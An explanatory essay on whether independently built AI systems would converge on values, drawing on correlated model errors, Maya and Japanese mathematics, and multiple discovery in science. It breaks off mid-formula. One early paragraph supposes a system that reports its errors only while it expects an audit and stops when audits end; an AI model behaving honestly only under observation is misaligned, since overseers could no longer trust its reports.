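# Would independently developed AI systems converge on the same values?

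## The question and the ideas it depends on

Whether independently developed AI systems would converge on the same values is a question in moral philosophy and in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The question is whether capable systems would treat the same things as important if several groups, with no contact between them, each built one from their own materials and by their own methods. If capable systems tend toward the same values whoever builds them, any one developer's choices matter less than they seem to, and it matters more whether the shared values are good. If the systems would differ, their values come from particular people and texts, and a different developer would have produced a system with a different character.

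Nobody has run that experiment with highly capable systems. Human history offers a rough substitute, because for long stretches of it whole peoples knew nothing of one another. They often reached the same results in mathematics. Their rules about killing, slavery and marriage often differed. An argument about AI systems builds on these two records, and it has three premises, the last of which rests on the other two:

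1. Isolated people tend to agree in mathematics and science.
2. Isolated people tend to differ in their norms.
3. So isolated AI systems would agree on facts more than on values.

The claim about agreement can be tested against mathematics developed by people who had no contact with each other, and against discoveries that several modern scientists made independently. The claim about norms can be tested against societies that developed separately and studies of moral rules across many societies. The claim about AI systems is the hardest to test. The nearest cases are networks that rediscover known solutions, chat models from rival developers, and models trained only on old texts.

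The argument depends mostly on the step from people to machines, which assumes that whatever made mathematicians agree, and whatever made norms differ, would also affect AI systems. If mathematicians agree because their subject exposes mistakes, it should expose a machine's mistakes too, but if they agree because they all have human brains, a machine might reach different conclusions. The philosopher Bernard Williams drew a more careful contrast between science and ethics. Many writers on AI add that intelligence and goals can vary independently. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects that claim for language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from a large body of human writing.

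The argument also confuses norms with values. Two peoples may both want to honour their dead parents, though one buries them and the other burns them. Their norms differ, but the value behind them may be the same, so a record of differing norms overstates how far values differ, by an unknown amount.

### Values, norms and conventions

A *value* is something an agent treats as worth promoting or respecting, as shown by its choices or stated reasons. A doctor who gives a patient bad news when a comforting lie would be easier values honesty. The definition does not require feelings, so an AI system that regularly accepts a lower score to report its own mistakes also values honesty in this sense.

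A *terminal value* is one that an agent holds for its own sake, as most people value freedom from pain. An *instrumental value* is one that the agent holds because it serves other values, as most people value money for what it buys. The distinction matters here because agents with very different terminal values can share instrumental ones. For example, a person who wants to found a hospital and a person who wants a yacht both need money.

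A *norm* is a rule about how to act that a group expects its members to follow, such as queuing in order of arrival. Unlike values, which belong to agents, norms belong to groups, and someone can obey a norm without caring about it. Some norms are *conventions*, meaning that a different rule would have worked as well. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right as long as everyone does the same, so we should expect isolated countries to settle on the same side only by luck.

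*Convergence* is the movement of separate parties from different starting points toward the same answer, as when two surveyors measure a mountain from opposite sides and get the same height. It requires more than agreement, since two copies of a document agree without having started from different places. *Independence* is the absence of contact, common ancestry or common training material that would itself produce agreement. Two pupils taking an exam in separate rooms have no contact, but if both learned from a textbook with the same misprint, they are not independent on the question it affects.

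### Four meanings of "the same values"

People who say that two AI systems have the same values may mean that the systems state the same principles. For example, both might name honesty and kindness when asked what matters in giving advice. This kind of agreement is easy to reach, and it doesn't show that the systems would judge particular cases the same way. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nunes and colleagues that found gaps between large language models' abstract principles and their judgments on concrete cases.

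They may instead mean that the systems make the same choices. Choices affect people more directly than motives do, but systems with different motives can make the same choices. One system may report its errors because it values honesty, and another because it expects an audit. When the audits stop, only the first keeps reporting.

Convergence may also mean that the systems give the same weights to their principles when these conflict. Suppose two systems score actions by adding up honesty and kindness, each running from −1 to +1. System A gives honesty a weight of 0.7 and kindness 0.3, and system B reverses these weights. An action that is both honest and kind scores +1 with both. Telling a painful truth, at +1 for honesty and −1 for kindness, scores +0.4 with A and −0.4 with B, so A tells it and B keeps quiet. A test without such conflicts would show complete agreement between them. Real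 models show differences of this sort when compared with people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) put moral vignettes to a range of models and sorted their judgments using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list of moral concerns, which includes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Relative to a human baseline, most models gave more weight to care and fairness than to the other three.

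The most demanding meaning is that the systems have the same terminal values, or ultimate aims, and that these are directed at the same things. The second condition is needed because two agents can have values of the same form and still be enemies. Suppose they must divide 100 units of resources, and each wants as many as possible for itself. If one gets x, the other gets 100 − x, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. Both would answer "I want as much as I can get" on a questionnaire, but "I" refers to a different agent in each case. Two agents who each want the total to grow, no matter who holds it, have no such conflict, because they rank every outcome the same way. Convergence on self-interest would therefore be convergence of a kind, but it would not make the systems' aims compatible.

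### When agreement is evidence

Suppose several AI systems did agree in one of these ways. One explanation would be an *attractor*, a position that many different starting points lead to, as every marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom. A rival explanation would be a *common cause*, a shared source that produces agreement whether or not the answer is right, like the misprinted textbook. Only an attractor gives us reason to expect that another system built elsewhere from different materials would also agree.

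Anthropologists ran into this difficulty in the 1880s. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage and descent customs of about 350 peoples and counted how often customs occurred together. In more than thirty of these peoples, parents took their names from their children ("father of Mary"). Husbands lived with their wives' families in 22 of them, compared with about 11 expected by chance, and had to avoid their wives' relatives in 14, compared with 4 expected by chance. Tylor concluded that such patterns depend on "causes acting over the whole range of mankind", which amounts to saying that societies have attractors.

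The statistician Francis Galton heard Tylor present the work and objected that the chance figures treat every people as a separate observation. If one people invented a custom and its neighbours borrowed it, or a dozen descendant peoples inherited it, the table counts one event many times. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018) restate the objection in *Parasites and politics*, describing customs from a common source as duplicate copies of an original. This is *Galton's problem*. Societies compared in a study may not be separate observations, because they may share a trait through contact or descent.

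Even distant societies can be linked by common ancestry. Tonga and Tuvalu lie more than 1,500 kilometres apart but have similar customs because both inherited them from one Polynesian population. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) give this example in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*. They also examined fifty of the most-cited cross-national articles on cultural values and found that only 8% tried to control for such links. When they re-ran twelve published correlations, on values and on economic development, with controls for geographical closeness and for descent as measured by language, half of the estimates became compatible with no association. Claims about what human societies have in common should be read with these links in mind.

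Galton's problem does less damage to evidence of difference. Contact and common descent mostly make societies alike. Where two related societies still disagree about a norm, their kinship is no excuse for the disagreement, and if anything it makes the case against a strong attractor better. (Neighbours do sometimes cultivate a difference in order to set themselves apart, so the point holds only as a rule.)

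The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out the logic for a layperson who hears two experts agree. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. However many followers repeat the guru's opinion, they add nothing to it, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru. Write H for the claim in dispute, and X and Y for the events that each expert believes it. What the agreement is worth depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false, and that ratio splits into two factors:

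P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The left factor measures how strongly X's opinion alone supports H, and the right factor measures what Y's opinion adds. If Y follows X blindly, the right factor is 1 divided by 1, so Y adds nothing. Goldman shows that Y also adds nothing if Y follows X only 40% of the time, but equally often whether H is true or false, because the factor is still 1.

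The same arithmetic works with an attractor in place of a true claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two independent systems would agree on some value with probability 0.9 if an attractor exists and 0.1 if none does. Their agreement multiplies the odds of an attractor by nine, so an observer who started at 50% should move to 90%. If the systems instead learned from the same texts, they might agree with probability 0.9 even without an attractor. Agreement is then equally likely either way, and the observer should stay at 50%. If their training overlaps only partly, so that the probability of agreement without an attractor is 0.6, the observer should move to 60%.

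Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that no purely formal proof can show that more independence always makes agreement better evidence. One such proof, by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, assumes that dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Since dependent groups agree more often overall, the assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false claims. If the groups instead agree equally often on false claims, the result reverses, and agreement within the dependent group is better evidence. Experts who talk to each other may rule out errors that neither could have ruled out alone. The value of agreement therefore depends on how the parties are connected, and in particular on whether that connection would have led them to agree on a wrong answer too. Wright adds that ten identical experts who decide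 separately are little better than one expert who checks the same evidence ten times. Ten AI systems with the same design and the same data are in a similar position.

### Counting independent observations

Statisticians have a formula for how much dependence costs. If n measurements each have variance s² and are independent, their average has variance s²/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The number of independent measurements that would give an equally precise average, the *effective number*, is therefore

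n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten parties with r = 0.9, the effective number is 10 / 9.1, or about 1.1, so together they provide little more evidence than one party would. With r = 0.1 it is 10 / 1.9, or about 5.3, so even slight dependence removes nearly half of the apparent evidence. Adding parties helps little, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

| Average correlation r | 10 parties count as | 100 parties count as | Upper limit |
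|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The correlation in the formula is between errors, because a tendency to get the same questions wrong reveals dependence. Raw agreement can't be used in its place. Ten mathematicians who get every answer right agree completely, but that is no reason to count them as one.

### Why chat models share so much

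Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a large body of text, much of it from the public internet, and picks up grammar, facts, styles and moral attitudes. At this point it can continue moral or immoral text with equal fluency. In *post-training*, the developer turns it into an assistant with a particular manner and priorities. The model trains on examples of good answers, then on scores for its own answers. These scores often come from a *reward model*, a separate model trained to imitate human ratings. Both stages can be a common cause of similar values in rival developers' models, because the developers use overlapping text and reward similar ideas of a helpful answer.

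Tests on questions with known answers show how large the dependence between models can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges, and adding more models with that correlation could not raise the number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model, from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as 1.41 independent judges. *Shared Item-Level Error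 Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimation tasks and reports a correlation of 0.591 between estimates from different models. With that correlation, thirty estimates count as 1.65 independent ones.

Greater ability does not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested three copies of one model on inferring what teammates believe. Three copies of the weaker GPT-5.4-mini were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers, and three of the stronger Opus 5.5 to 1.11. The truth of an answer can't explain why models agree on a wrong one, so they must share something else that does.

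What they share is less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests overlapping training text, similar post-training and similar architecture as causes, but does not separate their effects. Hossain and colleagues isolated one factor by giving three small open models further training with a common post-training method. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is evidence against that method as the cause, at least in small models, but the study did not test the rest of post-training.

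All of these figures depend on having agreed right answers. Kohli could count errors because a hundred people had labelled each item, and forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known. There is no agreed answer to whether honesty should outweigh kindness, so nobody can measure how much of the agreement comes from dependence rather than from being right. Evidence that the parties reached their values independently has to come from their history: whether they met, whom they descend from, and what they read.

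## Mathematics developed without contact

Greek, Babylonian, Indian, Arab and Chinese mathematicians lived on one connected landmass, where traders, scholars and armies carried methods from place to place for thousands of years, so agreement among them may be nothing more than borrowing. The Americas provide a better comparison. People in Mesoamerica, the region that runs roughly from central Mexico to Honduras, invented place-value numerals with a zero, probably independently. The first inhabitants of the Americas came from Asia more than 13,000 years ago, before anyone wrote numerals, and the Norse who reached Newfoundland around AD 1000 came too late and stayed too far north to have influenced mathematics in Mesoamerica. When the Spanish arrived there, they found no wheat, horses or iron tools, and the population had no immunity to the smallpox they brought. Regular contact in earlier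 centuries would probably have left some trace of these things.

### Zero in Babylonia, India and Mesoamerica

In a place-value system, a digit's value depends on its position, so the 3 in 345 means three hundreds. The writer needs a way to show an empty place, or 305 will look like 35. Babylonian scribes wrote numbers in base 60 from about 2000 BC, and for well over a thousand years they showed an empty place with a gap or not at all. By the third century BC they had a sign for it, though they seldom put it at the end of a number. Indian mathematicians had place value in base 10 by about the sixth century AD. In 628 one of them, Brahmagupta, gave rules for adding, subtracting and multiplying with zero, which made it a number in its own right. The Indian and Babylonian zeros may be related, because Greek astronomers adopted Babylonian base-60 fractions, including the zero sign, and Greek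 astronomy reached India in the early centuries AD.

Lounsbury's *Maya Numeration, Computation, and Calendrical Astronomy* describes the Maya number system, which works in base 20 with only three signs. A dot is one, a bar is five, and a shell is zero, so two bars and three dots make 13. Scribes usually stacked the places vertically with the lowest at the bottom. In ordinary counting, the third place was worth 20 × 20 = 400. In counts of days, it was worth 18 × 20 = 360, which is closer to the length of a year. Each higher place was again worth twenty times the one below it, so the first five places in a count of days were worth 1, 20, 360, 7,200 and 144,000.

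Lounsbury puts the origin of the notation at least seven or eight centuries before the Classic Maya period, which began in the late third century AD. The oldest surviving dates in place notation come from the first century BC, and the oldest surviving zero signs from the fourth century AD. The Maya probably received the system from peoples further west. Galton's problem therefore arises within Mesoamerica, and the region's several users of these numerals count as one case of invention. That case is still separate from the Old World, because Brahmagupta lived too late to be the source. The Babylonian zero is old enough, but anyone who borrowed it would presumably have borrowed base 60 too.

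### A number from the Dresden Codex

The Dresden Codex is one of four Maya books that survive out of thousands, according to National Geographic (2016). Several of its pages form a table for predicting the appearances of Venus, and the introduction to that table includes the number 9.9.16.0.0, in the usual modern transcription. Its value in days is:

| Digit | Worth of the place | Days |
|---|---|---|
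| 9 | 144,000 | 1,296,000 |
| 9 | 7,200 | 64,800 |
| 16 | 360 | 5,760 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | **Total** | **1,366,560** |

This total is a whole multiple of three periods that mattered to the Maya:

1,366,560 = 5,256 × 260 = 3,744 × 365 = 2,340 × 584

The first period is a ritual calendar of 260 days, which combines thirteen numbers with twenty day names. The second is the calendar year of 365 days. The third is 584 days, the Maya figure for the cycle of Venus from one first appearance as the morning star to the next. FAMSI, a foundation for Mesoamerican studies, lists the number as 9 × 260 × 584, with the prime factors 2⁵ × 3² × 5 × 13 × 73, which include 5 × 73 = 365. The number is therefore a multiple of 37,960, the smallest number divisible by all three periods. Only one in every 37,960 whole numbers is such a multiple, so luck is a poor explanation and someone must have calculated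 it.

In TU Berlin's reconstruction, the number is the interval from a day 2,200 days before the current Maya era began, around 3000 BC, to the base date of the Venus table. Both days are called 1 Ahaw 18 K'ayab because the interval is a whole multiple of both 260 and 365 days, which brings both calendars back to the same day name.

The modern average for the cycle of Venus is 583.92 days, so the Maya figure is too long by 0.08 days, or about two hours. Single cycles vary between about 580 and 587 days, so nobody could have found the average by timing just one. The small error accumulates, and using the Maya figure to place Venus 2,340 cycles earlier, or about 3,700 years, would give a date wrong by 187 days. Lounsbury finds signs that Maya astronomers corrected for this drift when they used the table to follow the planet, but used the rounded periods without correction in numerology. The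 long interval belongs to numerology, and its arithmetic is exact but served a religious purpose.

The Maya and the Babylonians both measured the lunar month, which allows a further check. Lounsbury reconstructs the ratios of months to days that two Maya cities used, and each ratio implies an average month length.

| Source | Average month in days | Difference from modern value |
|---|---|---|
| Copán: 149 months in 4,400 days | 29.530201 | 33 seconds short |
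| Palenque: 81 months in 2,392 days | 29.530864 | 24 seconds long |
| Babylonian astronomers | 29.530594 | under 1 second long |
| Modern | 29.530588 | |

The two Maya cities shared a culture but used different ratios, which suggests that each fitted its ratio to observations of the moon rather than simply copying the other. People on both sides of the Atlantic calculated the length of the lunar month to within a minute.

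### The same fractions in Edo and Basel

A second case is much later and better documented. Seki Takakazu was a samurai in Edo, now Tokyo, an accountant in the shogun's castle who taught mathematics in his spare time. Jakob Bernoulli was a professor of mathematics in Basel. Both looked for a quick way to add up powers, such as 1² + 2² + 3² + ... + n². Both found that one list of fractions gives the answer for every power, and both died before publishing it. Seki's pupils printed the list in 1712 and Bernoulli's heirs in 1713. The fractions are now called the Bernoulli numbers, but Kitagawa remarks in *The Origin of the Bernoulli Numbers* that mathematicians might just as well have named them after Seki.

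The list begins B₁ = 1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0, B₄ = −1/30, B₅ = 0, B₆ = 1/42. In modern notation the rule for the sum of the first n numbers, each raised to the power p, is

1ᵖ + 2ᵖ + … + nᵖ = 1/(p+1) × [nᵖ⁺¹ + C(p+1, 1)B₁nᵖ + C(p+1, 2)B₂nᵖ⁻¹ + … + C(p+1, p)Bₚn]

Here C(a, b) is a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose b things from a. These coefficients are the entries of Pascal's triangle. For squares, p is 2 and the coefficients that the rule needs are 1, 3 and 3. Seki's table has these in a column, with the fractions 1, 1/2 and 1/6 beside them. Multiplying each pair and dividing by 3 gives

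1² + 2² + … + n² = 1/3 × [n³ + 3 × (1/2)n² + 3 × (1/6)n] = n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6

With n = 4 the formula gives 64/3 + 8 + 2/3 = 30, which equals 1 + 4 + 9 + 16. Bernoulli boasted that he had used such a table to add the tenth powers of the first thousand numbers, a sum with 32 digits, in under eight minutes.

Seki probably had little contact with European mathematics. The Japanese government forbade travel abroad and from 1639 kept out all foreigners except Korean, Chinese and Dutch merchants. The Dutch never numbered more than twenty and had to live far from Edo. Kitagawa reports that Silke Wimmer-Zagier and Don Zagier searched for Dutch influence on Seki's mathematics and found none. Jesuit missionaries had worked in Japan before the closure, but they left before anyone in Europe had Bernoulli's general rule.

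Chinese books are a more serious complication. Seki learned from several of them, and he hand-copied and corrected one by the thirteenth-century mathematician Yang Hui that contains Pascal's triangle, some four centuries before Pascal. Ogawa's *The Bernoulli Numbers Discovered by Seki Takakazu* traces Seki's algebra to a Chinese method that Seki improved. Bernoulli drew on European work on sums of powers by Johann Faulhaber and Ismaël Boulliau. So each began from an old tradition that already had some of the tools, and those traditions may have had distant links. But Kitagawa finds neither the fractions nor the method for sums of powers in any Chinese book that existed by Seki's time. No record shows how Seki obtained them, so the case for independent discovery depends on the absence of any known source. The case is still good, and much better than for most discoveries within Europe, where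 rivals usually read the same journals and had friends in common.

Seki's work also overlaps with European mathematics in other areas. According to *Mathematical Treasures* (Swetz and Katz, 2008), the same 1712 book contains π to ten decimal places, an interpolation formula that Europeans credit to Newton, and a theorem on volumes that they credit to Pappus and Guldin.

Seki also shares the determinant with the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. A determinant is a number, calculated from the coefficients of a set of equations, that shows whether they can all hold at once. In the simplest case, ax + b = 0 and cx + d = 0 have a common solution exactly when ad − bc = 0 (provided that a and c are not both zero). For 2x − 6 = 0 and 5x − 15 = 0, the calculation is 2 × (−15) − (−6) × 5 = 0, and x = 3 solves both. In a manuscript of 1683, Seki worked out such expressions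 for larger sets to eliminate unknowns from difficult equations. Leibniz described the rule for three equations in a letter of 1693, which nobody printed until the nineteenth century. Neither could have read the other. But Leibniz and Bernoulli wrote to each other, so their two matches with Seki count as one comparison between Japan and Europe rather than two separate experiments.

### What stayed different

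Number bases did not converge. The Maya counted in twenties, the Babylonians in sixties and the Indians in tens. Tens and twenties turn up in many unrelated languages, but counting on fingers and toes can explain that. Lounsbury questioned a speaker of Bororo, a language of central Brazil. The speaker's word for five meant roughly "as many of them as my hand complete", the word for fifteen meant that one foot was finished, and the word for twenty referred to both feet. Ten and twenty are no more correct as bases than twelve, so the agreement between these languages has a common cause in the human body.

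Notation varied even between neighbours. The Aztecs also counted in twenties, but they drew a flag for 20, a tree-like figure for 400 and a pouch for 8,000, and did not use place value. Seki wrote algebra in Chinese characters, while Bernoulli used letters. Ogawa notes that Seki's notation remained the main one in Japan until Western mathematics arrived in the later nineteenth century. It did not become more like the European form in two hundred years of use, and Western notation replaced it only after contact.

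Mathematicians in these cultures also differed over which problems deserved attention. Nearly all surviving Maya numerals concern dates, and *Introduction to the Maya Codices* describes almanacs that tie rituals and predictions to cycles of 260 days, 584 days and 52 years. In Edo, mathematicians published hard problems as challenges, and rival schools competed to solve them, often keeping their methods secret. Bernoulli included the sums of powers in a book about probability, as something of a digression, and made no further use of them.

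The difference that would trouble a modern mathematician most is proof from axioms. European mathematicians inherited from Euclid the ideal of deriving every result from a few stated assumptions, though they have since disagreed about which assumptions to adopt. Seki's school had no such ideal, and the only book Seki published in his lifetime left out his methods. No Maya proofs, statements of method or treatises survive, but only four of thousands of Maya books do, so this is weak evidence about what the Maya once had. European mathematicians also did not always meet Euclid's ideal. Bernoulli inferred the general rule for sums of powers from a pattern in his table and did not prove it. He and Seki reached the same correct fractions without sharing a standard of proof, and neither met Euclid's.

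### Why the results agreed

A natural explanation is that counting and the sky forced the shared results and left everything else free. For the fractions this is literally true. Suppose someone wants a formula for the sum of squares and tries an³ + bn² + cn. The first three sums are 1, 5 and 14, which gives three equations:

a + b + c = 1
8a + 4b + 2c = 5
27a + 9b + 3c = 14

Only a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6 satisfy all three. Any other formula of this kind fails by the time n reaches 3, as anyone can check by adding up a few squares. Observation exposes errors in astronomy in a similar way, but more slowly. An astronomer who believed that Venus had a cycle of 590 days would be a month out after five cycles. Counting in twenties, however, causes no errors, and it is in choices like this that mathematical traditions vary.

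This explanation is incomplete, because people can reach the same correct answer for the sum of squares without noticing the same pattern in it. Faulhaber had written the sums of odd powers in terms of N = (n² + n)/2, so that the cubes add up to N² and the fifth powers to (4N³ − N²)/3. These formulas are as correct as Seki's and Bernoulli's, but the list of fractions does not stand out in them. To find the list, Seki and Bernoulli had to make similar choices about how to arrange the answer, and their similar backgrounds in algebra may have made those choices likely.

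Place value raises another problem for the explanation, because it is a tool rather than a truth, and a society can do without it. Egyptian and Roman officials ran large states with numerals that had neither place value nor zero. Yet at least two unconnected peoples invented it, presumably because it lets a few signs express numbers of any size. Some practices are therefore neither forced nor entirely free. They recur because they work well, even though alternatives also work, and a norm could recur for the same reason.

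Not every people counts far enough to face the question, either. Lounsbury describes Amazonian languages with words for "one", "two" and combinations of these, followed by "many". The 260-day calendar, which mattered to the Maya as much as the year did, has no obvious counterpart in the sky. Isolated people do not reliably ask the same questions, but when they do, they tend to agree on the answer if there is only one and mistakes are noticeable. So the first premise of the argument about AI holds conditionally.

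### Would other minds find arithmetic?

Comparing human societies can't rule out that they agreed because they all had human brains. Writers on extraterrestrial life have had to consider other kinds of minds. CosmicOS (2014) quotes the scientist Lancelot Hogben, who expected any beings who watched the sky and organised their lives by the seasons to share our concept of number.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argues in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that any mind that develops by trying simple processes first will come upon counting early, and will meet rival processes only much later, because these are far more complicated. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, had searched through the simplest possible computers by writing out, one after another, the smallest Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape by following a short list of rules. Among the first few thousand,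 some stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

Minsky added that arithmetic has no close variants. A species can have an alphabet slightly different from ours, but not a slightly different arithmetic. If we remove the number 4, so that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5, 7 and 9 have to be even, and once everything is consistent, only the names of the numbers have changed. If we instead make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3, and the system is no use for counting things.

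Minsky called these arguments very weak, and the experiment has gaps. Two people decided which machines were interesting, and writing the rules differently might change which machines come first. Adding one repeatedly is also much simpler than multiplication or prime numbers. Narens (1997) accepts that a technological species may need to add, multiply and compare numbers, but doubts that it needs the idea of the set of all natural numbers. He describes a system that has the operations without the set.

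In 1974 astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico sent a radio message of 1,679 binary digits, expecting its recipients to notice that 1,679 is the product of the primes 23 and 73 and to arrange the digits as a picture. Whyte argues in *Mathematical SETIbacks* that aliens need not have our concept of a prime number. The theorems would hold for them too, but the concept has a history and could have developed differently. Even on Earth, mathematicians disagreed for centuries about whether 1 is prime. Senders of such messages can reply that any recipient has built a radio telescope, which considerably narrows the range of possible minds.

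The philosopher Nicholas Rescher raises a much broader challenge in *Extraterrestrial Science*, published in the same 1985 volume as Minsky's paper. He argues that science is an interaction between nature and those who study it, so its content depends on their bodies, societies and interests. Nature's laws may be the same everywhere, but that guarantees only that the same question will get the same answer. Intelligent creatures that lived in dark water might understand currents better than we do and never suspect that there were stars. They might not use our concepts at all, in which case we could not say that they agreed or disagreed with us.

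The human record supports Rescher's view about interests, since even people who had the same senses and observed the same sky chose different problems. It gives less support to his view about concepts. The Maya and the Babylonians both thought in terms of months, cycles and whole numbers of days, and a modern reader can check their results. But they may have shared these concepts because both were human and observed the same moon.

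Minsky's best answer to Rescher is that some questions are unavoidable. Any creature that acts in the world has limited space, time and materials, so it needs to represent objects, causes and goals. If that is right, every capable mind will have the concept of a goal, just as it will have the concept of a number. But this gives no reason to expect those minds to have the same goals.

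## Discoveries made more than once in modern science

Too few unconnected peoples developed written mathematics for statistics to be useful. Modern science has hundreds of cases of *multiple discovery*, in which two or more people or groups make the same discovery independently, but the discoverers were much less isolated than the Maya or Seki. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 cases, including sunspots, which several observers reported around 1611, and oxygen, which Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley isolated separately in the 1770s. According to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, the discoveries in most of these cases came within ten years of each other.

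In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton published counts for about 260 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five and a few had more. Merton concluded that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, when a discovery is credited to one person, it is usually because publication made everyone else stop looking. Henry Cavendish's work provides a test, because he left much of it unpublished and others kept looking. They later made many of the same discoveries, including the law that electric force weakens with the square of distance. Merton also cited how much scientists worry about being first, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke. That worry shows they expect rivals to make the same discovery soon, though they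 may overestimate the risk.

### Newton and Leibniz

Calculus is the mathematics of rates of change and of areas under curves. Isaac Newton worked out his version in 1665 and 1666 and showed it to few people. Gottfried Leibniz worked out another in Paris in 1675 and published it in 1684, twenty years before Newton published a treatise on his own method.

They reasoned differently. To find how fast y = x² changes, Newton imagined x and y flowing through time at speeds ẋ and ẏ. In a tiny moment o, x grows by ẋo and y by ẏo, so

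y + ẏo = (x + ẋo)²

Subtracting y = x² and dividing by o leaves ẏ = 2xẋ + ẋ²o. Newton dropped the last term because o is vanishingly small, which gives ẏ/ẋ = 2x. Leibniz did without time and let x increase by an infinitely small difference dx. Then

dy = (x + dx)² − x² = 2x dx + (dx)²

In Leibniz's method, dropping (dx)² and dividing by dx gives dy/dx = 2x, the same answer Newton got. Neither man could properly justify dividing by a quantity and then treating it as zero.

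The two men did have some contact. In 1676 Newton sent Leibniz two letters through the secretary of the Royal Society. The letters contained results about infinite series, but Newton hid the central statement of his method in an anagram. Later that year Leibniz visited London, read one of Newton's manuscripts and took notes. According to the encyclopedia article *Multiple discovery*, Leibniz's independence went largely unchallenged until 1699, when a Swiss mathematician suggested to the Royal Society that he had borrowed from Newton. A committee of the society decided for Newton in 1712, but Newton was the society's president and wrote much of the committee's report himself.

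Historians now accept that Leibniz developed calculus independently, mainly because of his private papers. His symbols for integrals and differences appear in manuscripts from the autumn of 1675, before either of Newton's letters to him. In his notes on Newton's manuscript, Leibniz covered series and skipped the parts he could already do.

But Newton and Leibniz had learned from some of the same books. Both studied Descartes's geometry in a Latin edition with long commentaries, and both knew earlier methods for drawing tangents and finding areas. Newton knew the mathematician Isaac Barrow at Cambridge, and Leibniz bought Barrow's geometry lectures in London in 1673, although historians disagree about when he studied them. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about where European mathematics was heading in the 1670s, but weaker evidence about what people who had never read Descartes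 would have found.

### Darwin and Wallace

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace shared an even more specific source. In 1798 Thomas Malthus had argued that an unchecked population doubles at regular intervals (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), while its food supply grows only by equal steps (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). Hunger and disease must therefore keep numbers down. Darwin read Malthus in 1838 and saw that the same pressure acts on animals and plants. More are born than can survive, those with useful variations survive more often, and their offspring inherit the variations. Wallace had read Malthus in the 1840s and remembered the argument in 1858, while ill with fever in what is now Indonesia. He reached the same conclusion and sent Darwin an essay about it.

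Dated documents again support independent discovery. Darwin had written a long account of his theory of natural selection in 1844 and summarised it in a letter to an American botanist in 1857. He and Wallace had exchanged letters, in which Darwin mentioned twenty years of work on how species differ but did not explain his theory. Darwin's friends arranged for extracts from his writings to be read alongside Wallace's essay in London in July 1858.

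So neither Darwin nor Wallace took the idea from the other, but they had a great deal in common. Besides Malthus, both had read Charles Lyell on geology and Alexander von Humboldt on tropical travel, and Wallace had read Darwin's book about his own voyage. Both were English collectors who had seen similar species replace one another from island to island. Two lesser-known writers, William Wells in 1813 and Patrick Matthew in 1831, had already described natural selection briefly. All four wrote in English within sixty years of Malthus's essay, so counting them as four discoverers doesn't show whether a naturalist who knew nothing of Malthus or British geology would also have thought of natural selection.

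### Explaining the coincidences

The usual explanation is that such ideas are "in the air", so anyone with the right background can see them. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, contrasts this with the view that ideas come from individual creativity. The Psychologist illustrates the "in the air" explanation with the light bulb, which Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented at about the same time. If neither had been born, the argument goes, we would still have the bulb under another name. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, still gave genius a role, describing a genius as someone who makes discoveries that would otherwise have taken a whole group of lesser scientists.

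A more modest explanation is that when many people attack the same problem, each with a small chance of solving it, two of them will sometimes succeed by luck. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with 1,000 blindfolded pickers who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. Each picker misses a given apple with probability 0.999, so all of them miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that exactly one picker reaches for it is also about 37%, which leaves a chance of about 26% that two or more do.

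The general rule is the Poisson distribution. If a discovery attracts μ successes on average, the probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

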